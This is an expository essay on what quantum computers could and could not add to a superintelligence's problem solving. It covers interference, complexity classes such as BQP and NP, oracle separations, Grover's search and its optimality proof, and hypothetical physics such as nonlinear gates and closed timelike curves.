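# What quantum computers could and could not add to a superintelligence's problem solving

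## How quantum computers work and how speedups are measured

A quantum computer stores information in systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits and processes it by the rules of quantum mechanics. Yuri Manin, Paul Benioff and Richard Feynman suggested such machines in the early 1980s. Interest grew sharply after 1994, when Peter Shor discovered that quantum computers could factor large numbers efficiently and so break widely used encryption. De Wolf's lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) recount this history.

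A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at finding solutions, would still have to carry out its computations step by step. Ingenuity can cut the number of steps, sometimes enormously, but on some problems even the best possible method takes too many. What would change if some of the hardware were quantum? (Whether quantum hardware could help to bring such a system about is a different question, which turns on machine learning.)

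In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether a general method could find proofs of n symbols in about n or n² steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the letter at length in a draft of *The Limits of Quantum Computers*. If such a method existed, Gödel argued, machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, because the mathematician could choose a very large n and, if the machine found no proof, would have no reason to think further. Nobody has found such a method. Popular accounts of quantum computing often wrongly imply that a quantum computer would supply one.

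### Amplitudes and cancellation

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit has two numbers, an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1, and physicists write its state as α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩. Amplitudes can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|², so |α₀|² + |α₁|² must equal 1. After the measurement, the qubit is in the state that came up, and any other information in the amplitudes is lost.

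A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits. For 1,000 qubits that is about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, as Aaronson (2008) points out in the published version of *The Limits of Quantum Computers*. A probability distribution over 1,000 coin flips also takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers to write down, so the count alone does not make a quantum computer powerful. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative.

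A quantum gate is an operation on a few qubits that multiplies the list of amplitudes by a matrix. The matrix has to keep the sum of the squares at 1, and it follows that every gate is reversible. The Hadamard gate, H, acts on one qubit:

H|0⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

H|1⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Start with 0, apply H and measure, and the result is a fair coin flip. Now apply H a second time before measuring:

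H(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 = ½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩

The two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes +½ and −½, which cancel. The two routes to the outcome 0 both have amplitude +½, which add up to 1, so the measurement gives 0 every time. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference. A coin flipped twice is as random as a coin flipped once, because probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel. The teaching text *2.6.1 Interference* sets the quantum and coin calculations side by side, and they are almost the same line by line until the minus sign appears.

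### Why "it tries every answer at once" is wrong

The cancellation becomes useful when something stands between the two Hadamard gates. Suppose a device holds two hidden bits, x₀ and x₁, and the task is to find out whether they are equal. Let the device multiply the amplitude of |i⟩ by −1 whenever xᵢ is 1. Apply H to a qubit in state 0, use the device once, and apply H again. The amplitude of |0⟩ is then

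½((−1)^x₀ + (−1)^x₁)

which is 1 or −1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. One use of the device settles the question, where a classical program has to look up both bits. But the measurement does not reveal what either bit is. And without the last Hadamard gate it reveals nothing whatever, because both outcomes then have probability ½ regardless of the hidden bits.

A quantum circuit can evaluate a function f on an equal superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs in one run, and the final state contains every pair (z, f(z)). But measuring that state returns only one pair, chosen uniformly at random. A classical computer could do the same by picking z at random and computing f(z). If only one of the 2ⁿ inputs solves the problem, the chance of measuring it is one in 2ⁿ.

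Aaronson's 2021 Quanta Magazine column, *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, traces most of the confusion about quantum computing to one step, which is arranging an algorithm's gates so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel while those to the right answer reinforce each other. This has to be done without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. Shor managed it for factoring by using special mathematical properties of the problem.

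### Polynomial time, exponential time and the classes

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with n, the size of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which is polynomial growth because n is raised to a fixed power. Trying all strings of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential growth. At n = 100, the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps, while trying every string takes about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A computer a million times faster could handle n = 120 in the same time.

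The classes that matter here are sets of yes-or-no problems.

| Class | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a classical computer solves in polynomial time | Given a road map, can one get from every town to every other? |
| BPP | Problems that a classical computer with access to coin flips solves in polynomial time, with at most a 1/3 chance of error | Is this number prime? |
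| NP | Problems where a classical computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Does N have a prime factor of at least k and less than N? |
| NP-complete | The hardest problems in NP: a fast algorithm for one gives a fast algorithm for all | Can one color this map with three colors so that no neighbors match? |
| BQP | Problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, with at most a 1/3 chance of error | The prime-factor question again, by Shor's algorithm |

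The 1/3 error limit is arbitrary, since running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as desired. The prime-factor question can be used in place of factoring because answering it for different values of k identifies the factors. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown it to be NP-complete or expects to.

In the 1970s, Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen, and independently Michael Rabin, found fast tests for whether a number is prime. Their tests used random choices, which put the problem in BPP. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later found a fast test that uses no random choices, so the problem is also in P. Most researchers now suspect that BPP and P are the same class, which would mean that random choices are convenient but don't let computers solve any more problems quickly.

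BQP contains all of BPP, because a quantum computer can run any classical program and can make its own coin flips with Hadamard gates. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that BQP is larger, largely because of problems like factoring. A proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Whether they differ has been an open question since the 1960s.

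Almost all functions are provably out of reach for both quantum and classical computers, and the interesting ones are the rare exceptions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) different yes-or-no functions of n bits, but at most about C^C circuits with C gates, up to a constant in the exponent. De Wolf shows from this count that computing even 1% of the functions takes circuits of around 2ⁿ/n gates. The count covers every possible circuit, so superhuman design skill does not get around the limit.

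### Nothing uncomputable becomes computable

A classical computer can reproduce the output of any quantum circuit if it has enough time. As in the Hadamard calculation above, the amplitude of a final outcome is a sum over paths, where each path is one sequence of bit strings that the machine could pass through between gates. Each path's contribution is easy to calculate, and the classical computer can add them one at a time, reusing the same memory. The memory required therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, but the time grows exponentially because the number of paths does. Feynman argued for quantum computers partly on the ground that a classical machine would need too many parts to simulate a quantum system. De Wolf notes that this was not quite accurate, because the obstacle is the time required.

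So a quantum computer cannot compute anything that a classical computer could not eventually compute. Nielsen, in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics*, recalls that David Deutsch had already shown this for the universal quantum computer he proposed in 1985. The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem, which asks for a method that decides, for every program, whether it ever stops. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, discuss the observation that the formalism of quantum theory alone does not rule out processes that would compute uncomputable functions. By the argument above, however, no circuit of ordinary gates can do this.

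### The query model

Because it is so hard to prove anything about running time, much of the theory uses a simpler measure, the number of times an algorithm looks up a bit of its input. In this query model, the input is a string of N bits inside a black box, and only lookups are counted, not other work. A quantum algorithm can look up a superposition of positions in a single query.

The two-bit puzzle above is the smallest case of a problem that Deutsch and Richard Jozsa devised. In the general version, the N bits are guaranteed to be either all the same or exactly half 1s. A quantum algorithm can tell which with one query. A classical algorithm that must never err needs N/2 + 1 queries, because the first N/2 bits could be identical in either case. The speedup nearly vanishes if a small chance of error is allowed. A classical algorithm can check 20 random positions and answer "all the same"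 if they agree, and its chance of a mistake is about one in 500,000. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found a problem where a quantum algorithm keeps its advantage even when errors are allowed, but the difference is only between one query and n, the length of a hidden string.

The query model is useful because it lets researchers prove lower bounds, including for quantum algorithms. Its weakness is that real problems seldom come as black boxes. A programmer who has the description of a function can study it and may find a shortcut that no number of queries would reveal. A quantum advantage in the number of queries therefore doesn't establish an advantage in running time. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves out several famous query results, including Bernstein and Vazirani's, because nobody knows an efficient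 and useful way to implement the black box.

### What the comparison is with

A claim about running time may concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size, or the average case, meaning typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The two differ greatly for factoring. Half of all whole numbers are even and many of the rest have small divisors, so a random number is often easy to factor, but the product of two large primes is hard to factor. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that a worst-case speedup may be irrelevant to the inputs people care about, and that an average-case speedup is meaningful only if the distribution resembles those inputs.

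For most problems, nobody can prove how fast a classical algorithm could be, so researchers compare the quantum algorithm with the best classical one known. The claimed speedup for factoring rests on this comparison, which is reasonable because number theorists have worked on the problem for decades. The comparison is much weaker evidence of a speedup for a problem that few people have worked on. Several conjectured quantum speedups have disappeared when somebody found a classical algorithm that did about as well.

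A speedup in this sense also means that the number of steps grows more slowly with input size than it does on a classical computer, not that the quantum computer is faster by a fixed factor. For small inputs, the quantum computer will usually be slower and more expensive. The input size at which it becomes faster than a classical computer depends on clock rates, the time needed to load data and the overhead of error correction. For some problems, that size may be too large to matter in practice.

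### Logical qubits and Toffoli gates

The qubits described so far are ideal. A physical qubit, such as an atom or circuit, interacts with stray fields and warm objects around it, and this interaction acts like an unwanted measurement. The only known remedy is error correction, which spreads one logical qubit over dozens or even thousands of physical ones. Long algorithms need logical qubits. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits might have a few dozen logical qubits or none, and qubit counts can differ a thousandfold depending on which kind is counted.

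Quantum computers also need Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. It computes AND when the third bit starts at 0, and NOT when the first two bits are set to 1. AND and NOT are enough to build any classical program. Arithmetic often makes up most of a quantum algorithm, and it becomes a long sequence of these gates.

On an error-corrected machine, some gates take much more space and time than others. The Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard and the controlled-NOT (it flips one bit if another is 1), take relatively little. But a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs another gate, usually the Toffoli or a one-qubit gate called T. *Price and Payoff* (2026) traces the difficulty of adding this gate to the Eastin–Knill theorem, by which no error-correcting code lets a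 machine perform a complete set of gates in the simplest safe way, by acting on the physical qubits separately. Most designs get the missing gate by preparing "magic states" and using them up. *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model* (2025) estimates the resources each gate uses in blocks of space and time on the chip. A Hadamard gate takes between 1.5 and 7 blocks, while a Toffoli gate takes four magic states plus 39 to 68 blocks, not counting what is needed to connect distant qubits.

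So researchers estimate the resources an algorithm needs by counting its Toffoli gates. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) mentions a practical reason too: a classical computer can run a Toffoli circuit on ordinary bits, so designers can debug large arithmetic circuits long before a quantum machine can run them. The count may become a less useful measure, because *FTCircuitBench* (2026) reports that newer ways of making magic states are narrowing the gap in resources between gates that need those states, such as the Toffoli, and gates that don't.

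### Algorithms, classical computing and quantum hardware

A problem can become feasible to solve because someone finds a better algorithm, buys more classical computers, or uses quantum hardware to run an algorithm that classical hardware cannot run efficiently. People can easily credit one of these with gains that came from another, and factoring shows how much the gains differ in size.

For years the best practical method for factoring large numbers was the quadratic sieve, and then the number field sieve replaced it. Using only the leading terms of the two running-time formulas, the newer method is roughly a billion times faster on the same hardware for a 2048-bit number, a size commonly used in encryption. More classical computing also helps, up to a point. The largest number that anyone has publicly factored with the number field sieve, the 829-bit RSA-250, took about 2,700 core-years,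 which a million processor cores could complete in a day. But by the same rough formula, a 2048-bit number takes some 200 billion times as much work, more than any plausible purchase of computers could handle. Shor's algorithm, on a large enough error-corrected quantum computer, would reduce the growth in running time to a polynomial in the number's length.

A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding algorithms, both quantum and classical. It might find new quantum algorithms, but it might also find a fast classical method for factoring, which no theorem rules out and which would eliminate the most famous quantum speedup. There are precedents on a smaller scale. In 1965, Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time method for pairing up people from lists of whom each would accept. Without such a method, pairing up a thousand people could mean searching through an astronomical number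 of combinations. A fair measure of what quantum hardware adds therefore compares the two kinds of machine when each runs the best algorithm available for it.

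## Why quantum computers probably cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently

Gödel's proof-finding method would require a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, because a machine can check a proof of n symbols quickly, however hard the proof was to find. A quantum computer could run such an algorithm if BQP contained all of NP, but most theorists conjecture that it does not. Their evidence is largely theorems about algorithms that treat a problem as a black box, and people have drawn wrong conclusions from such theorems before.

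### Where BQP sits among the classical classes

Theorists have proved this chain of containments, where ⊆ means that the class on the right holds everything in the class on the left:

P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE

A problem is in the class PP if some randomized polynomial-time program answers yes with probability at least ½ exactly when the right answer is yes. For example, to test whether at least half of the settings of a formula's n variables make it true, the program can pick one setting at random and answer yes if the formula is true. But if the number of settings that make the formula true is only one below half, it would take exponentially many runs to detect the difference. PP is therefore, as far as anyone knows, far larger than the set of problems a real computer can solve efficiently.

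BQP lies in PSPACE because a classical computer can sum over a circuit's paths in polynomial memory. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang tightened the limit to PP, and Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), gives a short version of the argument. Build the circuit from Hadamard and Toffoli gates, which suffice for any quantum computation. Every path then contributes an amplitude of the same size, either positive or negative. If the paths to an outcome z contribute a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of z is

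(a₁ + a₂ + …)² = the sum of aᵢaⱼ over all pairs of paths

A classical program can sample this sum. It picks two paths at random and flips a coin for its answer if they end in different strings. If they end in the same string, it gives the answer the quantum computer would read off that string when aᵢaⱼ is positive, and the opposite answer when aᵢaⱼ is negative. The program is therefore more likely to give whichever answer the quantum computer gives more often, but usually only by an exponentially small margin. That margin is enough for membership in PP but too small for simulating a quantum computer in practice.

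PP also contains NP. So BQP and NP both lie between P and PP, and the chain leaves open whether either contains the other.

### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or that NP contains problems outside BQP, the class of problems quantum computers can solve efficiently. The second statement is at least as hard to prove as the first because it implies the first. If P equaled NP, an ordinary computer could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and a quantum computer could run the same program.

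People often claim to have proved that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published one such proof, "SAT requires exhaustive search", which Aaronson, in *Updates!*, dismissed as nonsense. Readers of his blog pointed out that the proof wrongly assumes any algorithm must work by splitting the problem into smaller subproblems. A valid proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including ones that no human would think of.

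### Evidence from oracles

Because no one has settled the question directly, theorists extend the query model to whole complexity classes. They give every machine the same black box, called an oracle, and count each query to it as one step. A statement is true "relative to an oracle" if it is true when every machine can use that oracle.

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved that, relative to almost every oracle with random answers, some NP problems take a quantum computer about 2^(n/2) steps, a limit that Grover's search algorithm reaches. A quantum computer that can only test candidate settings of a formula's n variables therefore needs exponential time to find a solution. Bennett and colleagues stressed that NP might still lie inside BQP. Their result rules out only a general quantum method for solving NP-complete problems efficiently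 without using their structure.

Preparing a special quantum state in advance does not get around the limit either. Such a state might take ages to prepare but then help with every formula of a given size. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson reports a proof that no such state of polynomial size is enough in the black-box setting. Even if the state encoded all the solutions, a measurement would extract only a tiny part of them.

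Bennett and colleagues also proved a lower bound for problems that have a short proof for either answer, yes or no. Relative to another kind of random oracle, some of these problems take a quantum computer at least about 2^(n/3) steps. The prime-factor question also has a short proof for either answer, namely a list of the number's prime factors, yet Shor's algorithm solves it in polynomial time by using the structure of the problem. A black-box lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that uses a problem's structure.

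Aaronson observes that NP-complete problems do not seem to share the properties Shor exploited. A fast algorithm also seems unlikely because every problem in NP can be rewritten as an instance of any NP-complete one. The algorithm would therefore have to find usable structure in every NP problem, including ciphers that people designed to have none. This argument persuades most theorists, but it applies equally to classical algorithms and is not a proof for either kind of machine.

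### Problems that quantum computers might solve outside NP

Theorists also ask whether quantum computers can quickly solve problems whose answers classical computers cannot even check quickly. The strongest form of this question compares BQP with the polynomial hierarchy (PH), a series of classes built on NP.

An NP question is whether there is an x that passes some quick test. A second-level question is whether there is an x such that, for all y, the pair passes. For example, is there a smaller circuit that agrees with a given circuit on all inputs? Each higher level adds another "there is" or "for all", and PH contains the questions with any fixed number of them. If P equaled NP, every level would equal P. Most theorists believe the levels are all different.

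Raz and Tal (2018), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, found an oracle relative to which BQP contains a problem outside all of PH. This had been an open problem since 1993, and Aaronson (2018) recounts its history in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*. The proof uses the fact that "there is an x" amounts to an OR over all possible x, and "for all y" to an AND over all possible y, so a question at a fixed level of PH becomes a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Raz and Tal described a way of generating inputs, based on a problem called Forrelation, that a quantum algorithm can tell from random bits with a small but useful advantage after a single query. No circuit with a fixed number of layers can get nearly as large an advantage unless it has more gates than any question in PH would produce.

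Together with the theorem of Bennett and colleagues, this suggests that BQP and NP are incomparable, meaning that each contains problems the other lacks. If so, a quantum computer could not efficiently solve some problems whose answers are easy to check, but could efficiently solve others whose answers have no short classical proof. Answers to factoring problems are easy to check, because anyone can multiply the factors together.

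*The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) separated the classes much further by constructing an oracle relative to which P equals NP while quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in P^#P. This is the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine could solve if it could also look up how many solutions a formula has. Counting solutions appears to be much harder than finding one. Relative to that oracle, classical computers can efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy (PH), but quantum computers are still far more powerful. Lance Fortnow and John Rogers had earlier found an oracle with the reverse arrangement, where quantum computers can efficiently solve only the problems in P, yet the levels of PH are all different.

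If a superintelligence discovered a fast classical algorithm for NP-complete problems, no argument that works for all oracles could show that the discovery made quantum hardware pointless.

A randomized classical program is an ordinary program with an extra input, the list of coin flips. One can fix that list, search over it or move it to another part of an argument. Such manipulations show that PH would collapse to its second level if randomized classical computers could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and theorists take this as evidence that they can't. Aaronson and colleagues explain that nobody can pull the randomness out of a quantum computation in the same way, because it arises only when amplitudes turn into probabilities at the end. As a result, there is no comparable theorem for quantum computers, and no other implausible consequence is known to follow if BQP contains NP.

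### How oracle evidence can mislead

The standard example of a misleading oracle result concerns interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has only polynomial time and some coin flips. IP is the class of problems where the verifier can be convinced of every correct "yes" answer and will almost never accept an incorrect one. In 1988, Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which IP misses some problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One problem in coNP is whether a formula has no solution. A few years later, Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP equals PSPACE, which contains coNP and much more. Without the oracle, then, a prover can convince a verifier that a formula has no solution, although the 1988 result had suggested otherwise.

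The proof works because the verifier has the formula. The verifier turns it into a polynomial, replacing AND with multiplication, and questions the prover about the polynomial's values at numbers other than 0 and 1. A black box returns values only for strings of 0s and 1s, so a verifier with only the box cannot do this check.

P and NP are equal relative to some oracles and different relative to others, so no oracle result can settle whether NP lies outside BQP when there is no oracle. However, Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer point out that almost all the known cases where oracle results were misleading come from the use of algebra in interactive proofs. Nobody has found a similar technique that speeds up search. Oracle theorems are good evidence about methods that ignore a problem's structure, but poor evidence about anything else.

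Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* that, relative to every classical oracle, a classical verifier can check a quantum computation by questioning several provers who cannot communicate. It is not known whether one prover is enough relative to every oracle. A more practical question is also open: whether a quantum computer can prove any of its results correct to a classical verifier without cryptographic assumptions.

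### Searching all proofs up to a given length

Aaronson uses unsolved mathematical conjectures to illustrate what a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would make possible. With such an algorithm, a computer could search through every possible proof and disproof of the Riemann hypothesis up to, say, a billion symbols long. He questions whether anyone would want to read a longer proof.

If each symbol is a single bit, there are 2^(1,000,000,000) candidates, or about 10 to the power 301 million. Checking one candidate is easy, but a classical machine might have to check them all. The best black-box quantum search needs about the square root of that number of steps, or roughly 10 to the power 150 million, which is still far too many to carry out.

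Brute-force search could find only very short proofs, even on the fastest possible computer. In an essay for PBS, Aaronson puts the limit on any computer's speed at about 10⁴³ steps a second, because the energy needed to run it faster would make it collapse into a black hole. If such a machine checked one candidate proof per step for 10⁸⁰ seconds, vastly longer than the age of the universe, it would get through all texts of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary text. A quantum computer running at the same speed for the same time would reach 100 characters, which is still too short to state most theorems.

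Mathematicians find proofs of more than 100 characters without considering nearly all of the candidates. They notice that a problem resembles another one, or invent a concept that makes a long argument short. AI systems had begun to do something similar by 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which exhaustive search could not have done.

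NP-complete problems are thought to be hard in the general case, but this does not limit progress on any particular conjecture. Known methods already solve some instances of these problems quickly while failing on others. The Riemann hypothesis may have a proof that a superintelligence could find in an afternoon. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* discusses the computer scientist Eric Baum's suggestion that much of what people call insight is finding short descriptions of what they observe. On this view, the human mind is a collection of shortcuts for a problem that is intractable in general. A superintelligence would have many more shortcuts and better ones, and no theorem establishes which problems they would let it solve.

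A superintelligence would still not know when it could safely stop looking for a proof, as it would with Gödel's method. If it finds no proof after much clever thought, its methods may have missed one. And if a problem has no pattern to exploit, cleverness does not help.

A fast general algorithm for NP-complete problems would also change AI. Aaronson notes that if the algorithm were efficient in practice, it could find the best possible weights for any neural network without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers now use to train networks.

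### Changing the laws of physics

Known physics gives little reason to think a superintelligence could build some other machine that does what a quantum computer cannot. Physicists have shown how an ordinary quantum computer could efficiently simulate a wide range of quantum systems, including some of the field theories that describe particles. The main gap in this evidence is gravity, which has no settled quantum theory. But several hypothetical changes to quantum mechanics would make NP-complete problems easy.

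The first is **nonlinear evolution**. Quantum gates are linear: the effect of a gate on a superposition is the sum of its effects on the parts. This is what keeps the one branch of a superposition that contains a solution from taking over all the others. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 what would happen without it. Put n qubits into an equal superposition of all candidates, compute into one extra qubit whether each candidate is a solution, apply Hadamard gates to the first n and measure them. With probability at least ¼ they all come out 0, and the extra qubit is then in a state proportional to

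(2ⁿ − s)|0⟩ + s|1⟩

where s is the number of solutions. If s is 0, the qubit is exactly |0⟩. If s is 1, it differs from |0⟩ by an angle of about 1/2ⁿ, far too small to detect. Ordinary gates preserve the angle between two states, but a suitable nonlinear gate could double it each time, so about n uses would make the two cases easy to tell apart. Aaronson doubts that this would work with imperfect equipment, because the same gates could magnify a tiny error just as quickly and the usual methods of error correction no longer apply.

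**Postselection** means keeping only the runs of a computation in which some chosen event happens. It would make solving a formula easy, because a computer could guess a setting at random and postselect on its being correct. In practice, the computer has to repeat the run until the event occurs, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts for an event of probability 1/2ⁿ. Aaronson proved that a quantum computer able to postselect without having to repeat runs could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PP. Replacing the square in the measurement rule with any other fixed exponent, even 2.001, would also let a quantum computer efficiently solve at least all of these problems.

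A **closed timelike curve** is a path through space and time that returns to its own past. David Deutsch proposed in 1991 that whatever travels around such a loop must be consistent with itself, if necessary by being random. In the grandfather paradox, a time traveler is born with probability ½ and goes back to prevent the birth with probability ½, which is consistent. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how a computer with such a loop could solve an NP-complete problem by evaluating a single candidate. The candidates are numbered, and one number goes around the loop through a program that keeps it if it is a solution and otherwise replaces it with the next, returning to 0 after the last. If there are four candidates, 0 to 3, and only 2 is a solution, the program changes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 3 to 0. Any probability on those three numbers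 would move toward 2 and never return, so the only consistent history has 2 going around the loop from the start, without any search having found it.

Aaronson and John Watrous proved in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) that such loops would let both classical and quantum computers efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so quantum computers would no longer have an advantage in which problems they could solve efficiently.

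Physicists doubt these changes mainly because they tend to permit signals faster than light. For example, a machine that could copy an unknown qubit, which quantum mechanics forbids, would permit them. Alice and Bob, far apart, share a pair of qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Bob uses the machine to make 20 copies of his qubit and measures each one. If Alice has already measured hers, his qubit is 0 or 1 and all the copies agree. If she has not, his results are 20 random bits. Bob therefore learns at once whether Alice made a measurement.

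In *Grover search and the no-signaling principle*, Bao, Bouland and Jordan (2015) examined four modifications of quantum mechanics, including copying quantum states, postselection and a changed measurement rule. They found that each modification allows faster-than-light signals if and only if it allows searches faster than Grover's, and that the resources needed for one are at most polynomially greater than those needed for the other. This makes the square-root limit look less like a mathematical accident, though the result covers only the theories they studied and depends partly on how one treats measurement in a nonlinear theory.

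Aaronson has proposed going further and treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the second law of thermodynamics, so that violating it counts against a theory. This is a weaker argument against time machines or nonlinear gates than the one from faster-than-light signals, because a purely mathematical discovery could overturn it. He therefore divides the principle into a mathematical claim, such as P ≠ NP, and a physical claim that no process in nature gives an exponential speedup for black-box search. An efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem would refute the mathematical claim but not the physical one.

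## Grover's search algorithm and the quadratic limit

In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that finds one marked item among N with about √N queries. A classical search without clues needs about N/2 on average. The items are usually candidate solutions that don't have to be stored, such as all 2ⁿ settings of a formula's n variables, and a query is one run of the test that recognizes a solution. Bennett and colleagues had already proved that a quantum search without clues needs at least on the order of √N queries, so, as Aaronson points out, the proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal predates the algorithm.

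Grover's algorithm applies to any problem whose candidate solutions a computer can test, so it gives quantum computers some advantage on a very wide range of problems. In theory, it reduces a trillion steps to about a million. Much of that gain is lost in practice because a quantum computer has to run the steps one after another and runs each one slowly.

### How the algorithm works

Suppose that exactly one of N candidates passes the test. The algorithm starts by applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit, which gives each candidate the amplitude 1/√N. It then repeats a round of two operations:

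1. Run the test, and multiply the amplitude of the candidate that passes by −1.
2. Replace every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the mean of all the amplitudes.

The sign flip alone changes no probabilities, but it leaves the marked candidate's amplitude far below the mean, m, and all the others slightly above it. Reflecting about the mean then raises the marked amplitude and lowers the others a little. The computer can perform this reflection exactly, without calculating m, by applying Hadamard gates to every qubit, flipping the sign of every string except 00…0, and applying the Hadamard gates again.

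With four candidates, one can do the whole calculation by hand. If the third is marked, the amplitudes are:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the sign flip (mean ¼) | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| After the reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A measurement now gives the third candidate with certainty after a single query, where a classical search may need three. A second round would lower the chance of measuring the right candidate to ¼, the same as a random guess. The sign flip would change the amplitudes to 0, 0, −1, 0, with a mean of −¼, and the reflection about that mean would change them to −½, −½, ½, −½.

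A picture explains why. The unmarked candidates always share the same amplitude, so one can draw the state as an arrow in a plane, with one axis for the marked candidate and the other for all the rest together. Each round turns the arrow by a fixed angle φ, where cos φ = 1 − 2/N, and the arrow starts at φ/2. Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, gives the exact chance of success after T rounds:

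sin²(Tφ + φ/2)

For four candidates, φ is 60°, so the arrow starts at 30° and one round brings it to 90°, the axis of the marked candidate. For large N, φ is about 2/√N radians. A quarter turn is π/2 radians, so the search takes about (π/4)√N rounds. A search of a million candidates takes 785 rounds, and running it for twice as many reduces the chance of success almost to zero. The last few rounds add little to the chance of success, so stopping early, and starting over if the measurement fails, reduces the average number of rounds by about 12%, according to Zalka's calculation.

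If t candidates pass the test instead of one, the number of rounds falls to about (π/4)√(N/t).

### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

Could a cleverer sequence of gates turn the arrow faster? The proof that it cannot compares runs of the same algorithm on different black boxes. One box is empty, meaning that no candidate is marked, and each of N other boxes marks a different candidate y. Let the algorithm make T queries, and let qᵢ(y) be the size of the amplitude that it puts on candidate y at query i when the box is empty. Zalka's version of the argument then runs as follows:

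1. Replacing the empty box with the one that marks y only flips the sign of y's amplitude, which moves the state by at most 2qᵢ(y) at query i. The gates between queries preserve distances between states. So at the end of the run, the two states are at most 2(q₁(y) + … + q_T(y)) apart.
2. The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares. The squared distance is therefore at most 4T(q₁(y)² + … + q_T(y)²).
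3. Now add this up over all N boxes. At each query the squared amplitudes on all the candidates total 1, so over T queries they total T, and the sum of the squared distances is at most 4T².
4. If the algorithm always finds the marked candidate, the N final states must be perpendicular to one another, or no measurement could tell them apart reliably. The single final state from the empty box cannot be close to many perpendicular states, and the squared distances have to total about 2N.

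So 4T² must be at least about 2N, which means T must be at least about √(N/2). Each query spreads a total weight of 1 over N candidates, so most candidates get very little, and the algorithm needs many queries before marking one of them makes a detectable difference.

This bound is about 0.71√N, below the 0.79√N queries that Grover's algorithm uses. The gap arises because step 1 adds up the shifts as if they all pointed in the same direction, whereas in Grover's algorithm they follow an arc. Zalka accounted for the arc and closed the gap by proving that, for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a higher average chance of success than Grover's. Measuring some qubits partway and adapting the later gates doesn't help, because a quantum computer could postpone those measurements to the end.

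The argument places no limit on the work done between queries, so it covers every algorithm that treats the test as a black box. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) deals with an easier problem, identifying only which block of candidates contains the marked one. A modified version of Grover's algorithm solves this problem with fewer queries than a full search.

### Speeding up searches that are already clever

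People rarely solve difficult problems by testing every candidate. For example, suppose a formula has n true-or-false variables and each of its conditions involves three of them. Grover's algorithm searches all the settings in about 1.41ⁿ steps, but a randomized classical method due to Uwe Schöning takes only about 1.33ⁿ. An ordinary computer using Schöning's method will be faster on large formulas, so a useful quantum algorithm has to speed up the better classical method.

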